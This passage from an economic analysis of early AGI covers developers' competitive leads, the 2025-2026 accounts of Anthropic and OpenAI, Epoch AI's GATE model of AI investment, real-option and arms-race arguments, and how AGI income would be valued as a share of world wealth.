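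The generality of the product makes this worse for sellers. Two systems that can both do nearly any cognitive work are close substitutes almost by definition, whereas narrow programs may do different things. Specialised versions won't help sellers much, because every developer can have its AGI build them. Customers who can get the same work anywhere will buy the cheapest, so developers will cut their prices until they cover only the cost of the accelerator and its power. If one developer finds a site with very cheap electricity, the others will look for similar sites, and the saving will go to the owners of the land or the power station.

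This argument amounts to setting S to zero in the formula. It doesn't change what a developer earns during its lead, and the $550 billion gain already assumes that nothing survives afterwards. The run would be a bad investment only if the products became interchangeable within about 15 days. The argument is stronger against later runs. If every new model costs $50 billion and each lead is shorter than the one before, the next run will eventually be unprofitable, however much it would benefit customers.

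One reply is that developers learn from their customers. When a programmer accepts one of an agent's changes and rejects another, the developer learns which was better, and a rival with fewer users gets less of this feedback. This probably helps today's developers, but customers can refuse to share their data. Mowshowitz lists the rules on retaining customers' data among the reasons Anthropic's Fable model struggled, and Sacra notes that some American companies offer Kimi K3 with a promise to keep no data. A system that learned a new job as quickly as a person would also need less feedback, and a rival might buy some of the data that remained valuable.

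Scale offers better protection. A developer that runs 2 million copies for a year spreads the cost of a $50 billion training run over 17.5 billion hours, or $2.85 an hour. A developer with 200,000 copies has to recover $28.54 an hour. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of hardware, neither could pay for its next run, and developers would drop out until the survivors could charge enough to cover it. So a market with very expensive training runs would probably have few sellers, with margins well above zero. But a margin that only covers the next run gives investors an ordinary return, and even that margin could disappear if a government or a chip maker paid for good open models for reasons of its own.

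The most serious problem for the argument is that a lead might reinforce itself, so that developers don't converge. Suppose that AI's abilities, on some measure, double every year. A developer that is six months ahead then has a model 1.4 times as good as its nearest rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to three months for both of them, the same six months makes its model four times as good. The rival stays six months behind, but its product becomes a worse substitute. Developers would converge only once the good methods ran out and progress slowed. Nobody knows when that would happen, and the leader could earn a great deal before then.

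Today's customers behave partly as they would if AI products were interchangeable. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

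But few of Anthropic's customers had left. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, so customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5 per cent of its second-quarter revenue, much less than we would expect if buyers saw no difference between sellers.

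Relative model quality seems to affect growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, though he says seasonal patterns may also have contributed. Revenue still grew during that period, but customers were still discovering what AI could do for them, so a market that had stopped growing would be a better test of their loyalty.

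### Developers' accounts in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's accounts. Anthropic filed it in October and added third-quarter results a week later. Press reports made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. The operating result is revenue minus all running costs, including research.

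| | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | – | −20.9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | −8.1 |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | 4.7 | about 3.4 | −1.7 |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | 11.6 | about 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

The OpenAI figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which also reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025. About $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of financing that investors could later convert into shares. Anthropic did not spend that money on running the business, so its operating result is a better guide than its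 net loss to whether its models make money.

Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Herrera and Kahn, while revenue was $16.3 billion, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars. The company's whole computing bill for the same six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share that served customers at less than a third.

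Subtracting the cost of serving customers leaves about $6.5 billion, most of it for research. A $140 million training run of 10^26 operations would account for about 2 per cent of that, and ten such runs for about a fifth. The rest must have gone on experiments, larger models, abandoned runs and other work. C in the formula is therefore mainly the cost of finding out how to train a model, and counting only the final run would greatly underestimate it.

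This also explains how a model can be profitable while its developer loses money. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and earns $2 billion from it the next year, after paying to serve customers. The model has earned twice its cost, but if the developer spends $5 billion on a second model that same year, the company loses $3 billion. If the second model also earns twice its cost and the third costs $25 billion, the following year's loss is $15 billion, even though the first two models were very good investments. Had the third model cost $8 billion, the company would have made $2 billion that year. A developer in this position reports losses as long as its spending on new models grows by a larger multiple each year than its models return.

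Anthropic's accounts roughly fit this pattern. In the first half of 2026, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving its customers by $13.9 billion. That is more than the $12.65 billion the whole company spent in 2025, when it did much of the research behind the models it was selling in 2026. It still made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year because of its spending on staff, sales and its next models. The comparison slightly overstates the return on the older models, because it leaves out the cost of selling them and of finishing some of them in 2026.

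A sceptic could object that a developer can't stop spending on the next model, so the money is closer to a running cost than an investment. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. This supports the sceptic on how quickly a model loses its earning power. It doesn't show that a developer's lead lasts six months, because many customers presumably switched from an old Claude model to a newer one, and Anthropic kept their business. For an early AGI, it suggests that six months of high earnings from one run is a reasonable guess, and that the developer would need to have a successor nearly ready by then.

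Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are a small example of accelerator owners taking a larger share. Anthropic, quoted by Rijo, attributed its loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. According to Sacra, revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times spending on computing. At the earlier ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on computing and made an operating profit. Some of the extra spending may have gone to research, but Anthropic attributes most of the fall in its margin to the short-term contracts.

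Anthropic has responded by booking capacity far in advance. Its commitments, nearly all for computing, total $895.4 billion. Sacra reports that about half of this is due before 2031 and $69.8 billion is due within a year, roughly four times what Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover all the commitments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit in September, so it could withstand a bad year but not a decade of poor results.

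Contracts like these would be extremely valuable if early AGI arrived while they were running, even if a rival built it. They offer no protection if AGI comes late or demand for its work is weak. In the example, 2 million accelerators at $2.00 an hour cost $35 billion a year, whether or not anyone wants to buy their work.

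## How much investors would spend if they foresaw the result

A developer that earns $600 billion from a $50 billion training run will soon have imitators, and so will the owner of an accelerator that pays for itself in 76 days. Investors who correctly anticipate such returns keep putting money in until the last dollar earns only an ordinary return. For accelerators, that means until an hour's work sells for $2.00. The number of accelerators at that point, in millions, is

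N = (100 ÷ 2)^e = 50^e

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Accelerators | Purchase cost | Yearly revenue at $2.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 million | $0.3 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 1 | 50 million | $2 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 1.25 | 133 million | $5.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 1.5 | 354 million | $14 trillion | $6.2 trillion |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | $100 trillion | $44 trillion |

Elasticity matters so much because the price falls so far, from $100 to $2.00, which is between five and six halvings. At an elasticity of 1, each halving doubles the number of copies that buyers want, and at 2 it quadruples it. Raising the elasticity by just 0.1 adds nearly half to the final stock of accelerators. The estimates of elasticity discussed earlier ran from about 1 to 3, and at 3 the formula gives a bill of $5,000 trillion, ten times the wealth of the world's households.

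The rule also assumes that many owners compete. A single owner of all the accelerators would stop adding them sooner, because each new one would lower the price of the work done on all the others. At an elasticity of 2, it would stop at 625 million accelerators, when the work still sold for $4.00 an hour.

### Where the demand curve breaks down

The result at an elasticity of 1 is at least imaginable, because fifty million accelerators would need about 100 gigawatts of power and earn less than 1 per cent of world output. The $100 trillion figure is harder to imagine. It would mean running 2.5 billion copies around the clock, which would supply as much labour as 11 billion full-time employees, three times the world's workforce, all of it cognitive. Bottlenecks in physical work would make demand less elastic long before there were that many copies.

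Buyers would also have to spend $44 trillion a year on this work, more than a third of everything the world now produces. A demand curve shows what people would buy if their incomes and all other prices stayed the same, which they couldn't with a purchase this large. If the copies made the world much richer, people could afford more of the copies' work and the curve would move outwards, but otherwise buyers would run out of money.

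The $2.00 figure wouldn't hold either. The accelerators would need about 5,000 gigawatts, while the world's power stations now generate about 3,600 on average. The purchase alone would use up three years of the world's saving, so lenders would want more than 10 per cent interest. Each accelerator lasts four years, so just replacing old ones would cost $25 trillion a year.

Some of these errors make the $100 trillion estimate too high and others make it too low, so no simple correction will fix it. A better estimate needs a model in which spending on AI and the size of the economy affect each other.

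### Epoch AI's model of the whole economy

*GATE* (2025) sets out the equations of one such model, Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In this model, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and tries to give people the most satisfying consumption over time, valuing satisfaction a year from now 5 per cent less than satisfaction today.

The planner can divide AI spending among computing hardware, research into better hardware and research into better software. The model measures the combined result as effective computing, which is the number of operations the hardware can perform multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since the start of 2025. About 30 per cent of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

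Each year the planner divides this computing between training and running models. At the start AI can do 10 per cent of the tasks in the economy, and it can do all of them once the largest training run reaches about 10^36.5 effective operations. The share starts to rise when the largest run is about a millionth of that size, and each further tenfold increase in training adds about 15 percentage points. The planner can also replace some training by letting a model work longer on each task. Up to a limit, using a hundred times as much computing to run the model on a task has the same effect as ten times as much training.

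Running AI models supplies digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task is the computing assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. The hardest tasks need about 30 H100s per digital worker at first, compared with one accelerator per copy in the worked example. Computing that the planner uses for training can't do paid work, so the planner has to choose between having more workers now and more kinds of worker later.

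The tasks then combine with buildings and machines to produce output:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Here Y is output, K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is general productivity (held constant), and T is the combined amount of all tasks done. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so bottlenecks matter. The table shows what the formula implies if AI does some share of the tasks in unlimited amounts, before anyone adds buildings or machines.

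| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers can't change jobs | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as much | 1.8 times as much |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

Higher output gives the planner more to divide among consumption, AI and ordinary capital. More spending on AI automates more tasks, which raises output again. A computer finds the best plan by guessing 160 years of these choices, then adjusting them until further changes bring no improvement.

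### Twenty-five trillion dollars in a year

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best choice for the model's planner in 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI. That was 24 per cent of world output and more than a hundred times the model's starting level of spending on computing, $200 billion. The world saves about 27 per cent of its output for all purposes, so the planner would invest nearly that much in AI alone.

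Their explanation is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would transfer much of this to AI. An investor who could collect all of it would gain $25 trillion by bringing full automation forward by six months. This explains well why private investors might spend so much, but it doesn't quite explain the planner's choice. The planner gains from extra output, not from wages going to AI instead of people, and the table above shows that most of the extra output comes when few tasks are left for people to do.

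The $25 trillion is therefore mainly what investors would pay to reach full automation sooner, including the automation of physical work. The model doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual tasks, so it assumes AI will learn to lay bricks with enough training. Early AGI would fall well short of full automation. If it could do only the 34 per cent of tasks that Barnett classed as remote work, it would raise output by roughly the amount in the first row of the table, and investors would have much less reason to hurry.

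The assumption that full automation requires 10^36.5 operations is also questionable. It comes from Cotra's comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the model allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. By late 2026, models trained with around 10^26 operations were doing a good deal of skilled work, so the default looks too high even after allowing for better software. A lower requirement would make the payoff come sooner but leave less for the planner to buy, so its effect on the $25 trillion figure is unclear.

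Epoch AI warns users that the model's results are not Epoch's forecasts. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns, and says that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". They can't fully explain why the planner's spending is so far above real spending, and they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They also report that some critics think the model is too cautious, because it leaves out any effect of AI on general productivity and can't represent AI software improving itself rapidly while the economy grows at an ordinary pace.

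### What would hold spending down

Suppliers can't expand a hundredfold in a year at constant cost, so the model raises the price of new hardware steeply as the planner buys faster. Adding a quarter of the existing stock of computing in one year makes the new hardware cost about twice its normal price. Adding as much as already exists makes it cost ten times the normal price, and adding twice the existing stock makes it cost 39 times. The formula is probably too harsh at that speed, because the real stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025 and buyers paid far less than 39 times the normal price.

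Most of the $25 trillion would go on the extra cost of getting chips quickly. *GATE* puts the computing available for running AI at the start of 2025 at 10^28 operations a year. Starting from that stock, raising yearly spending on hardware from $200 billion to $25 trillion, 125 times as much, would buy only about four times as many chips.

Investors always buy fewer accelerators when costs are higher, but they don't always spend less in total. If expansion doubles the purchase price in the worked example to $80,000, an hour on an accelerator costs $3.60. At an elasticity of 2, investors then buy about 770 million accelerators and spend $62 trillion instead of $100 trillion. At an elasticity of 1, they buy 28 million instead of 50 million, but their spending rises slightly, to $2.2 trillion.

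Some delays can't be shortened by spending more. A chip factory typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to begin production, according to a survey of 635 projects that *GATE* uses to set its costs of expansion. If investors had to pay for accelerators two years before earning anything from them, the rent needed for a 10 per cent return would rise from $2.00 to about $2.34. That would cut the final stock by 14 per cent at an elasticity of 1 and by 27 per cent at 2. The delay would affect the first year's spending more, because a factory started in 2025 could not have produced chips that year.

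Potlogea and Ho tested two other reasons for spending less. One is that firms capture only part of the benefit of their research. To test this, they had the planner act as though each dollar of research did only ten cents' worth of good, which barely changed its investment in 2025. This is probably because doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 per cent even in the standard version, so the planner would not have put most of its money into research anyway.

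Doubt about the technology mattered more. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50 per cent chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30 per cent of tasks. The planner learned the truth only when automation passed 30 per cent or stalled there. With both changes in place, investment in 2025 fell from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, or some $16 trillion. The pessimistic case is close to an early AGI that never learns physical work. Investors certain of that outcome would spend even less, but Potlogea and Ho don't give a figure.

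Spending stays high despite the even odds of disappointment because investors care about the average outcome, and the good outcome is so much larger. The same is true in the worked example if investors think elasticities of 1 and 2 are equally likely. They buy about 770 million accelerators for $31 trillion. If the elasticity is 2, each hour of work sells for $3.60, enough to make up for the losses in the other case. If the elasticity is 1, the price falls to the $0.40 cost of power and hosting, about 520 million accelerators stand idle, and the owners lose nearly everything they paid. People would call that a disastrous bubble, even though the investors had judged the odds correctly.

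### The value of waiting

Investors who can wait for more information have a further reason to hold back. Suppose a $50 billion training run has an even chance of earning $150 billion or nothing. Starting now is worth $25 billion on average. If the developer could find out within a year whether the method works, it could avoid paying for a failure. Waiting would then give it an even chance of a $100 billion profit, which is worth about $45 billion after discounting. So the developer should wait, even though the run is a good investment today.

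Waiting is worth less if a rival won't wait. If a year's delay would halve the successful developer's earnings to $75 billion, waiting is worth only about $11 billion, and the developer should start at once. Waiting also reveals nothing if the only way to learn whether a method works is to try it at full scale and every developer waits for another to try.

Economists call the right to put off such a decision a real option. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies this idea to a firm that spends a constant amount on AGI research each year and can launch whatever it has built at any time. The profit it would make from launching jumps up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash. The paper's examples include the 1973 Lighthill report, which helped end an earlier period of AI investment in Britain, and the advances in deep learning from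 2006.

The firm launches when its expected profit reaches β/(β − 1) times the break-even level, where β is greater than 1 and depends on the pattern of jumps. If β is 2, the firm waits for twice the break-even profit. While it waits, it continues the research, so the option to postpone the launch increases the total spent before any income arrives and doesn't give investors a reason to withhold their money.

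More frequent or larger jumps can make the launch earlier or later, depending mainly on whether breakthroughs outweigh backlashes. Gries and Naudé nevertheless conclude that AGI will take too long and cost too much for most private firms, leaving it to governments or companies the size of Google and Alibaba. They put no real sums into the model, so it can't support a conclusion about what firms can afford. The threshold also rises with the money the firm has already spent, although a firm deciding when to launch should ignore costs it can't recover. Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a new company can raise enormous sums if investors believe in the result. But both depend on very large firms for computing, so the prediction was not entirely wrong.

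### What would push spending up

The planner in Epoch AI's model pays for each discovery once, whereas competing developers can each pay for the same one. In the earlier race for a six-month lead, up to twelve developers each paid for a training run when a planner would have paid for only one. Competition leads developers to spend too little on research that others can copy and too much on research whose main reward is finishing first. The model's research variant includes only the underspending.

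Governments may accept less than an ordinary return if they fear falling behind for good. A government that only wanted its money back would keep buying accelerators until an hour's work sold for about $1.54. At an elasticity of 1, that would raise the number of accelerators from 50 million to 65 million and the cost from $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion. A government that saw computing as a matter of national survival might buy many more.

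*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when such a fear would be justified. The report, from the policy research organisation RAND, simulates two groups of countries, one of which gets advanced AI 3 to 24 months before the other. The leader can build on its advantage because it learns how to improve the technology by using it widely, and better technology encourages wider use. Higher income also pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's methods and catches up in adoption.

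When hardware is plentiful, even a small lead keeps growing if the rate at which use improves technology, multiplied by the rate at which better technology increases use, exceeds the product of the two rates at which the follower catches up. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, the first product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The leader pulls far ahead within 20 years, even though its AI never speeds up AI research directly. In another, the products are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the follower soon catches up.

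A shortage of hardware can slow the leader, but it can also protect the lead if extra income lets the leader buy chips faster than the follower can. If investment in other capital is slow, the income gap takes longer to grow but still grows.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found both outcomes across a wide range of assumptions. How often each occurs is poor evidence about the real world, because nobody has measured how strongly use and technology reinforce each other, so Sytsma picked the two rates at random between 0 and 1. When hardware is plentiful, about two-thirds of these picks favour a growing lead, even if the follower catches up as fast as the simulations allow. The model also assumes AGI that can replace human workers completely, which early AGI can't.

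The simulations also do not predict how much countries would spend. Sytsma assumes that a richer country puts an extra 0.3 to 10 per cent of its GDP into AI infrastructure each year. The same share of world GDP would be $360 billion to $12 trillion. The useful result for investment is that a follower gets far more for its effort if it acts while the gap is small than if it acts later. A government that believed this would spend before AGI had earned anything. If its rival reasoned the same way, the two might match each other's spending and end up no further apart than before.

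Households could get into a similar contest. In Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work on some uncertain date, and each household then receives a share of the AI labour that depends on how rich it is that day:

share ∝ (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

A household that is 10 per cent richer than another gets 10 per cent more AI labour if λ is 1, and 21 per cent more if λ is 2. Every household therefore has a reason to save before the date arrives. But Maresca's households start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they all save the same amount and none gets more AI labour than the others.

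With λ at 1, saving starts at around 80 per cent of output, or $96 trillion a year in today's economy. Without the contest, people who expect to be much richer later would consume more now, and saving would be negative for the first 5 to 12 years. Maresca calls the 80 per cent figure extreme and expects real households to respond less. The saving goes into capital of every kind, so the figure is an upper limit on the money available for AI, not an estimate of AI investment.

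Maresca describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less. That conclusion assumes that the amount of AI labour and the odds of AI arriving in any given year are both fixed. In practice, savings would pay for chips and data centres, which would provide more AI labour and might bring AGI sooner. With 20 million accelerators and an elasticity of 1, another accelerator would do $5.00 worth of work an hour at a cost of $2.00, so saving to buy it would benefit society even if every household did the same.

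The contest weakens further if investors correctly anticipate AGI. If households can buy shares in developers and chip makers at prices that already reflect AGI, an extra dollar of savings buys only a dollar's worth of future AI income. In Maresca's formula, the rich also receive a bonus, which is most plausible if wealth buys political influence or access to private companies whose shares most people can't buy.

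## From annual revenue to a share of world wealth

The world's households own roughly $500 trillion. Investors in the example would buy $2 trillion of hardware, or 0.4 per cent of that wealth, if the elasticity of demand were 1, and $100 trillion, or 20 per cent, if it were 2. Once owners were steadily replacing worn-out accelerators, the average one would be two years old and worth about half its purchase price, so the shares would settle at around 0.2 and 10 per cent.

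These figures are based on the hardware's cost, which equals its value only if the hardware earns an ordinary return. A developer with a lasting advantage, or a chip maker that nobody can match, owns something worth far more than it cost. Investors have to value that from the income it will bring in.

### Turning an income into a price

Marking down every future payment at the discount rate and adding up the results gives a simple formula for an income that continues for ever:

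value = income ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of the income)

Income here means what the owners can take out each year after running costs, taxes and the investment needed to sustain it. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an income of $1 trillion a year is worth $10 trillion if it stays flat, $20 trillion if it grows by 5 per cent a year and $100 trillion if it grows by 9 per cent. If it grew as fast as the discount rate, this method would no longer give a finite value.

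The formula suits assets that are continually renewed, such as a developer that regularly produces competitive models, but not a single early AGI model, which might earn money for only six months.

### Why growth changes the discount rate

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they want a higher return before they will give up spending now. Economists write this as

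r = ρ + θg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which people mark down satisfaction just because it comes later. Aversion to uneven consumption, θ (theta), measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. In that case, when consumption is growing by 20 per cent a year, savers want a return of about 20 per cent to make up for being richer next year, plus ρ for the wait.

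The table takes ρ as 1 per cent and values an income that starts at $1 trillion a year.

| θ | Growth of the economy | Discount rate | Value if the income stays flat | Value if it grows with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | $33 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 1 | 20% | 21% | $4.8 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 1.5 | 2% | 4% | $25 trillion | $50 trillion |
| 1.5 | 20% | 31% | $3.2 trillion | $9.1 trillion |

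An economic boom therefore makes a flat income worth much less. An income that grows with the economy keeps its value if θ is 1, because the faster growth offsets the higher discount rate. If θ is 1.5, even that income loses more than four-fifths of its value.

*GATE* sets θ at about 1.5. It cites a review of 2,735 estimates of 1/θ, which economists call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The estimates for the United States average about 0.6, which makes θ about 1.7. The review also found lower values of θ in richer countries and where more people own shares, so the investors who set share prices may have a lower θ than the average household. *GATE*'s impatience rate of 5 per cent is probably too high, because it comes from discount rates for money, which usually already include an allowance for growth.

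*Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (2022) explains that economists have not settled whether θ is above or below 1. The answer determines whether faster growth lowers or raises prices. If θ is 0.8 and ρ is 1 per cent, an income that grows with the economy is worth $167 trillion at 2 per cent growth and $500 trillion at 4 per cent. At 5 per cent, its value has no limit. Nobody would pay an unlimited price, so either such growth couldn't last or investors would not expect to keep the income.

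The equation gives the discount rate for a safe income, and it is one reason interest rates may reflect what investors expect. The 10 per cent in the worked example is higher than 3 per cent because it includes an extra return for risk.

*Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) objects that a single discount rate and a single growth rate hide several separate risks. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning $1 trillion a year for ever or nothing. An analyst who multiplies the earnings by the probability of success and discounts at 10 per cent values the project at $5 trillion. Another analyst ignores the probability, discounts the $1 trillion at 20 per cent and gets the same answer. If the project then succeeds, the first analyst raises the value to $10 trillion, while the second still values it at $5 trillion. The first method is better for AGI, because much of the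 risk would disappear on the day the system worked.

### What current prices require

OpenAI sold shares at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion in May. The two valuations add up to about 0.4 per cent of the world's household wealth. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calculates how much the two companies would have to earn to justify them.

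Peterson's main case discounts future income at 15 per cent. Revenue grows for ten years, the share of revenue left over as cash rises to 25 per cent, and income then grows by 2 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, OpenAI needs yearly revenue of $1.3 trillion by the tenth year and Anthropic needs $1.5 trillion. Their combined $2.8 trillion is about 2.3 per cent of today's world output. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and 40 per cent of revenue left over as cash, they need only $733 billion between them. In October 2026, investors were discussing prices of about $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which would require combined revenue of $5.4 trillion in the main case.

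So a claim on 0.4 per cent of the world's wealth might require annual revenue equal to 0.6 to 2.3 per cent of current world output. Early losses raise the requirement. When Peterson included a reported forecast that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030, the company's required revenue rose from $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

About three-quarters of the value in the main case comes from income after the tenth year. If rapid economic growth raised the discount rate from 15 to 25 per cent, that later income would be worth about three-quarters less. AGI could therefore lower the share price of an AI developer whose income did not keep up with economic growth.

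### When other wealth changes too

Dividing the value of AGI assets by $500 trillion assumes that the value of everything else stays the same. Suppose developers, accelerators, and the factories and power stations that supply them gain $50 trillion in value. Their share of world wealth depends on what happens to the original $500 trillion.

| Change in other wealth | Total wealth | AGI's share |
|---|---|---|
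| None | $550 trillion | 9.1% |
| Firms that AGI displaces lose $30 trillion | $520 trillion | 9.6% |
| Land gains $100 trillion | $650 trillion | 7.7% |
| A higher discount rate takes off 40 per cent | $350 trillion | 14.3% |

The displaced firms might be consultancies, outsourcing companies and software makers whose customers could get the same work from a copy of the AGI for a few dollars an hour. These firms' share prices would fall as soon as investors expected this, perhaps years before sales fell.

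Land could gain value because a richer world would compete for a nearly fixed supply. Energy might gain because AI could use it to produce much more valuable work. In the world that 80,000 Hours describes when introducing Shulman's ideas, a cent's worth of electricity can produce medical advice or research that costs hundreds of dollars today. The owners of electricity could charge far more than a cent for it if it were the scarcest input, but if chips were scarcer, as in the worked example, chip owners would collect most of the extra value.

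Faster growth alone could produce the result in the last row. If θ is 1 and growth rises from 2 to 20 per cent, flat incomes such as fixed rents lose 86 per cent of their value. If just under half of non-AGI wealth earned such incomes, the total value of non-AGI wealth would fall by 40 per cent. AGI's share would then rise by more than half, even if its owners earned no more than before.

The share also depends on how investors pay for the hardware. If they fund $100 trillion of accelerators by consuming less, total wealth rises from $500 trillion to $600 trillion, and accelerators make up 17 per cent of it. If they fund them by building fewer houses and factories, total wealth stays at $500 trillion and the share is 20 per cent.

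### Where income goes once machines can do everything

Labour now receives about half of the world's income. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that in an economy with AGI most income would eventually go to computing power, and labour's share would tend to zero. The argument assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that total computing power will keep growing without limit. It also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and computers earn what they add to output.

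Some work, such as growing food or producing energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed while everything else grows. If people did some of the bottleneck work by themselves, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy, so computers eventually do all of it, with or without human help. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

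Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount needed to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People still earn wages, because employing a person frees computing for something else. But an employer won't pay a worker more than the computing needed to replace them costs, so wages stop rising with output. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). This share is a half when computers can do as much work as all the world's people, and 1 per cent when they can do 99 times as much.

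The brain-based estimate used earlier implies that 40 million H100-equivalents could do the work of about 42 million full-time employees. The world has more than three billion workers, so computing would have to grow more than seventyfold to bring labour's share down to a half. This would take less than five years at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates of the computing each copy needs would shorten this time. All of this applies only once AI can also do physical work, which early AGI can't.

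Restrepo argues that wages wouldn't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up an AI-free zone and earn as much as before by working in the old way. This argument fails if the AGI economy can outbid the zone for the land or energy that the zone needs. Restrepo replies that the total income from wages and such resources would still rise, but this increase wouldn't help a worker who owned no land.

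Computing can also receive nearly all the world's income without making up nearly all its wealth. Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given and doesn't subtract what it costs. In the worked example, 2.5 billion accelerators earn $44 trillion a year, but owners spend $25 trillion of that on replacements and about $9 trillion on power and hosting. The remaining $10 trillion is an ordinary 10 per cent return on a $100 trillion investment. AI developers get nothing extra in Restrepo's model, because everyone can use the same AI.

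Trammell told Patel that full automation could move capital's share in either direction. It would fall if people soon had nearly all the automated goods they wanted, because the value of one more would then fall faster than the quantity rose, and people would spend the rest of their money on things only humans can provide. Restrepo answers that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch, such as with an AI therapist who is always available and never tired. That would cap what a human therapist can charge, unless the patient wants a human.

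Past automation is a poor guide to this because it has always left people doing part of the work. Trammell said that capital's share of income from American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50 per cent when economists count labour along the whole supply chain. Patel cited the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the world has at least a trillion times as many transistors. Even so, Trammell expects new automated products to take most spending.

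He added that people who never tire of what capital can buy will save more than people who do, and will eventually own most of the wealth. Most spending will then follow their tastes. Even if the average person wanted to spend mainly on human services, most of the world's income could still go to capital.

### Shares as insurance against AI

Most people's future pay is worth more than anything they own, and they can't sell it. Someone who fears that AI will take their job can get some protection by buying shares in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, calculates how much such buying could add to the price of those shares.

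In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises the world's total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20 per cent.

Chen assumes that households dislike risk so much that they value a dollar after the leap about three times as much as a dollar before it. They therefore pay a lot for shares that do well if the leap happens. They would protect themselves completely if they could, but they can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

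| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares per dollar of yearly dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

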